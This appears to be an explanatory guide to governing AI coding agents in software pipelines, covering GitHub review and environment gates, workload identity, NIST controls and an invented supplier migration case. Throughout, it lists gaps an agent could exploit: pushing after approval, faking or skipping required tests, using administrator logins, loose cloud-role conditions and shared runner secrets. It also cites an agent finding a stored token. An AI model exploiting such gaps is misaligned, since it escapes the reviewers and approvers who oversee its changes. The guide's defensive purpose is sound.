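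An agent can push a new commit seconds after a reviewer approves the previous one. GitHub can then either dismiss the old approval, or keep it and require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest changes. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams worried about someone adding unapproved content. Any team that lets an agent push code should worry about this.

The other option compares accounts, so whoever directs the agent can approve what it pushed, which is the same gap as in Alice's payment. Requiring two approvals helps because at least one must come from somebody else, but it doubles the reviewing work.

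Required tests have a similar weakness. Anyone with write access to the repository can set the result of any test, so an agent with that access could mark a test as passed that never ran. The team can prevent this by accepting results only from the app that runs the tests. GitHub also accepts skipped tests, so an agent might satisfy the rule by editing the build instructions to skip one. If the team names a code owner for those instructions, a person has to approve the edit.

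Administrators are exempt from all these rules by default, so an agent that uses an administrator's login is also exempt unless the team applies the rules to administrators.

### The gate before production

On GitHub, an environment is a named destination for a release, such as "production", with its own rules and secrets. A job releasing software to an environment has to wait until it meets those rules. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says that a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, but only one reviewer has to approve. Listing two people therefore doesn't require both to approve, and listing a large group recreates the problem of the shared channel.

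Reviewers need only read access to the repository. This supports separation of duties, because a database owner can approve a release without being able to change the code. The team can also stop whoever started a release from approving it, but this rule compares accounts, so people can still approve releases that their agents started under separate accounts.

While a job waits for approval, it can't use the environment's secrets, such as a production password. This protection is weaker if jobs run on the company's own machines. GitHub warns that those jobs don't run in an isolated container, so an agent with access to the same machine might reach the secrets another way.

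Some of the settings are less strict than they sound. A team can allow releases from "protected branches only", but if nobody has protected any branch yet, every branch can release, including the agent's. Administrators can also bypass the gate by default.

### Workload identity

A build that releases software needs access to the company's cloud systems. Teams used to store a cloud password for this in GitHub, where it worked until somebody replaced it. Workload identity removes the need for a stored password because the job proves which program it is each time it runs. GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, named after the standard it uses, describes four steps:

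1. An administrator tells the cloud provider which GitHub jobs may use which cloud role.
2. When a job runs, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the repository, branch, environment, commit and account that started it.
3. The job presents the token to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks the token against the administrator's conditions and returns a credential that lasts only as long as the job.

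The token in GitHub's example expires 300 seconds after it is issued. Its subject field contains `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:prod`. If the cloud role requires exactly that subject, only a job for the "prod" environment can get the credential. Such a job can't start until a reviewer approves it, so the approval also controls access to the cloud.

The connection's security depends on the condition the administrator sets. If the condition specifies only the repository, a job on the agent's own branch could leave out the environment, avoid the reviewer and still get the production credential. Even with a correct condition, a harmful script that reviewers have merged and approved gets the same credential as a good one.

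The cloud provider can add further limits. AWS recommends a permission boundary on every agent's role, which caps what the role can do even if somebody edits its permissions. Without one, an agent that can edit permissions could increase its own. A session policy narrows the role for a particular task. Conditions can restrict use to certain regions, times or networks. With a network condition, for example, a thief can't use a stolen credential from outside the company's network.

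Some secrets will remain, such as keys for older services, and they should stay out of the repository. NIST reports that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent reads files like these as part of its work, and the PocketOS agent found its token in one. If a key does get into the repository, the team has to revoke it and issue a new one, because deleting it from the latest version of a file leaves it in the earlier versions.

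### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. If a company with 40,000 customers starts with 5% of them, a fault caught before the next stage reaches only 2,000 people. GitHub can require a successful release to staging before anyone merges a change. It can also hold a production release until an outside monitoring service approves it, although that feature is still in preview.

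An agent can often have more independence to roll back to the previous version than to release a new one, because people have already reviewed the version it is restoring. The permission should cover only the most recent approved version, since older ones may have known security flaws.

Rolling back a program doesn't restore its data. If a new version deletes a database column, the old version will look for a column that no longer exists. Teams therefore usually change a database in stages. They add the new structure, copy the data, switch the program over, and delete the old structure only when nobody will need to roll back. Microsoft recommends practising recovery from common agent failures, such as unwanted changes to data or thousands of tickets created by mistake.

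### NIST's controls and its work on agents

Many organisations, including American federal agencies, organise these measures around NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Three of its controls cover most of the access rules in a pipeline:

| Control | What it requires | How it applies to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Someone manages each account, approves its creation, reviews it and removes it when nobody needs it | The agent has its own account, an owner and an end date |
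| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation identifies duties that different people must perform and sets access to match | Whoever directs the agent can't approve its merge or release |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | The agent can push to its own branches, and only an approved job can reach production |

These controls are general, and NIST plans to adapt them to AI through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. By early December 2026, the project had released only an outline for predictive AI, a different use. "Super Intelligence" in the title simply means AI, because a September 2026 executive order told federal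 agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. In mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the project as soliciting comments. NIST used more than 600 responses to the project's concept paper to write ten design principles, which it published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten. A practice guide with working examples will come later. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that the centre plans to demonstrate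 agent identity in a software delivery setting.

Guidance on tokens is further along. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that on 15 September NIST and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published final guidance on how to issue, check and manage tokens. NIST cited an attack in which foreign actors used forged tokens to steal more than 60,000 emails from one federal agency. Organisations deploying agents now can use this guidance and the general controls, but they have to work out for themselves how to apply them to agents.

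### A supplier's agent migrates a table

In this invented example, a company that services boilers has 1.2 million records of past visits in a production table called `visits`. Staff typed the dates as text, so the company hires a supplier to copy the records into a new table, `visits_v2`, with dates that software can sort. Nobody edits old visits, so the copy can't go out of date during the work.

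T. Berg, the supplier's project lead, directs an agent that has its own account. At the client, J. Whitlock owns the code and P. Nair owns the database. The agent writes the migration script but never holds a production credential. Instead, a job in the client's pipeline runs the script after Whitlock has merged it and Nair has approved the run. The client records these grants, with all dates in January 2027:

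| No. | Permission | Resource | Level | Approver | Start | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent: read | Repository and build logs | 4 | Whitlock | Mon 11, 09:00 | Fri 15, 17:00 |
| 2 | Agent: push commits and open pull requests | Branches whose names start with `migration/` | 3 | Whitlock | Mon 11, 09:00 | Thu 14, 17:00 |
| 3 | Agent: create, fill and delete tables | Staging database with invented visits | 3 | Nair | Tue 12, 09:00 | Thu 14, 17:00 |
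| 4 | Agent: start the migration job | Production environment, from the main branch | 2 | Nair | Thu 14, 09:00 | Thu 14, 17:00 |
| 5 | Job: read | Production table `visits` | 2 | Nair | Nair's approval of each run | End of the run, or 60 minutes |
| 6 | Job: create and fill | Production table `visits_v2` | 2 | Nair | Nair's approval of each run | End of the run, or 60 minutes |
| 7 | Job: delete, if the final checks fail | Production table `visits_v2` | 3 | Nair | Nair's approval of each run | End of the run, or 60 minutes |

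Entry 7 has a higher level than the other production entries because the original table stays intact, so deleting a failed copy loses nothing. The register doesn't allow the agent to merge its own work, change the build instructions or delete `visits`, so the client's systems block all three.

By Wednesday, the agent's script has copied 10,000 invented visits in staging, and Whitlock has reviewed and merged it. On Thursday morning the agent starts the production job, which waits for Nair's approval. The request lists the exact commit, the tables the script reads and writes, the expected number of rows, the staging result and how to undo the change. Nair reads the script, sees that it writes only to the new table, and approves the run at 10:02.

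Nine minutes later, the job fails its checks because 312 records have dates like "early March 2016", which the script can't read. This problem didn't appear in staging because the invented visits there all had dates in a standard format. The job deletes `visits_v2` and stops.

The agent then writes a second script that would print those 312 records in the build log so it can examine them. Whitlock finds no fault in the code and merges it, leaving the decision about the data to Nair. Nair rejects the run at 10:55, commenting that the records include customers' names, addresses and notes about where they hide spare keys. A GitHub workflow fails when a reviewer rejects one of its jobs, so this run never receives the production credential.

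The credential would have allowed the script to work, because a job that copies the table needs read access to all of it. The refusal therefore depended on someone who had read the script and knew what the table contained.

The agent needs only the dates, so one of Nair's colleagues exports those 312 entries without the rest of the records. The agent revises its script and tests it on the exported dates in staging, and Whitlock reviews the new version. Because the script has changed, Nair has to make a new decision, and approves the run at 15:10. By 15:32 the new table has 1.2 million rows and passes its checks.

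The two approved runs had production access for 31 minutes in total. If the client had instead given the supplier a production password from Monday morning until Friday evening, the access would have lasted 104 hours, about 200 times as long.

At the handover on Friday, the client removes everything that could restore the supplier's access, including anything that has already expired:

| What the client removes | Who removes it | Test |
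|---|---|---|
| The agent's repository account and tokens (entries 1, 2 and 4) | Whitlock | An old token can't read code, push it or start a job |
| The agent's staging login and test tables (entry 3) | Nair | The login fails, and the 312 real dates are gone |
| The cloud role for the migration and the condition that let jobs use it (entries 5 to 7) | Nair | A new job can't get a credential for that role |
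| Berg's guest account | Whitlock | Berg can't sign in |

The third row is easy to forget because the job's credentials expired with each run, but the condition that let GitHub jobs request them had no end date. If that condition had stayed in place, another approved job could have used the migration role months later. The client keeps the old table for 30 days while it moves its staff to the new one in stages, and then one of its own employees deletes the old table.

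### What the log must record

Suppose a manager notices in April that some visits have the wrong dates and asks who authorised the change. No single log has the answer, so the investigator has to follow a chain of records:

| Record | What it shows | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Database log | The migration role filled `visits_v2` on the afternoon of 14 January | Session identifier |
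| Cloud log | The provider issued that session to run 4812 | Run number |
| Build record | The agent's account started run 4812 with commit 9f3c | Run number |
| Approval record | Nair approved run 4812 at 15:10 after seeing a particular request | Commit |
| Pull request | Whitlock approved and merged commit 9f3c | Ticket number |
| Ticket and grant register | Berg assigned the task, and Whitlock and Nair granted the access | |

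Without the shared identifiers, the investigator would have to match events by time, which is unreliable when several jobs run at once. Microsoft recommends an identifier that follows a request from the agent to the tool and then to the system it changes. It also warns that a log containing only the model's replies looks like an audit trail but is useless to investigators.

The token GitHub issues to each job contains several of these details, including the commit, run number and environment. Its "actor" field identifies the agent's account in this case, because the agent started the job. An investigator who mistook that field for the approver would conclude that the agent had authorised its own work. The approval therefore needs its own record, including the request as Nair saw it. Refusals belong in the log too, since Nair's comment explains why the supplier never received the full records.

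If the agent had used Whitlock's login, the records would name Whitlock as the person who wrote the script, reviewed it and started the job.

People disagree about how useful an agent's own notes are. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket suggests having agents save their output to a text file at each stage of a task. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs from the systems it used. The notes may help explain why the agent wrote a faulty script, but the database log is better evidence of what the script did.

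The supplier holds the detailed record of the agent's run, so the client needs its own logs of what happened in its systems, stored where the agent can't change them. The client also needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep its record and report incidents. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

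Logs also have to be kept long enough to be available when someone discovers a problem. TechRadar cites a false tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model that went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. A client that kept its logs for only 30 days would have had no relevant logs left to examine in either case, or in the April investigation.

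### Costs and common failures

The client's controls take staff time. Suppose setting up the roles and conditions takes three hours, Whitlock's three reviews take 40 minutes each, Nair's three decisions take 10 minutes each, and the handover takes 45 minutes. The total is 6 hours 15 minutes. If the next migration can reuse the roles and needs only half an hour of setup, its total falls to 3 hours 45 minutes. For a one-off change to a few dozen harmless records, Whitlock could probably do the work more quickly by hand.

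The migration also finished more than five hours after the first run failed. The quickest fix would have been to make the agent an administrator of the production database. Microsoft calls giving an agent a broad role to unblock a pilot "the fastest way to create long-term risk", because teams seldom narrow the role once the agent works. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter, but a role granted the day after a review could go unreviewed for three months. A team that must grant a broad role should set an end date at the same time. AWS also has a tool that drafts a narrower role from logs of what the agent used. The draft needs checking, since it could include permissions the agent shouldn't have used.

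A supplier with agents at 12 clients may be tempted to use one key for all of them because it is easy to manage. A leak at one client would then expose the other 11, and the supplier would have a reason to delay replacing the key, since doing so would interrupt work for all 12 at once. With workload identity, each client's job authenticates with its own identity, so the supplier doesn't need a shared key.

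Temporary access often lacks an enforceable expiry. A system can't enforce "until the migration is finished" unless somebody records that the migration has finished. The grant register should reject any entry without an expiry date and time. If the work overruns, the approver can extend the grant, and the register will show who extended it.

Another common problem is that nobody is responsible for the agent. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology services company Avanade, told IT Brew about an internal rule that every agent needs a named contact for breakdowns before anyone uses it. Beath said the question of who that is often "has no real answer". At the boiler company, Berg is the contact until the handover on Friday. The agent has no access after that, but the client still needs someone to look after the new table.
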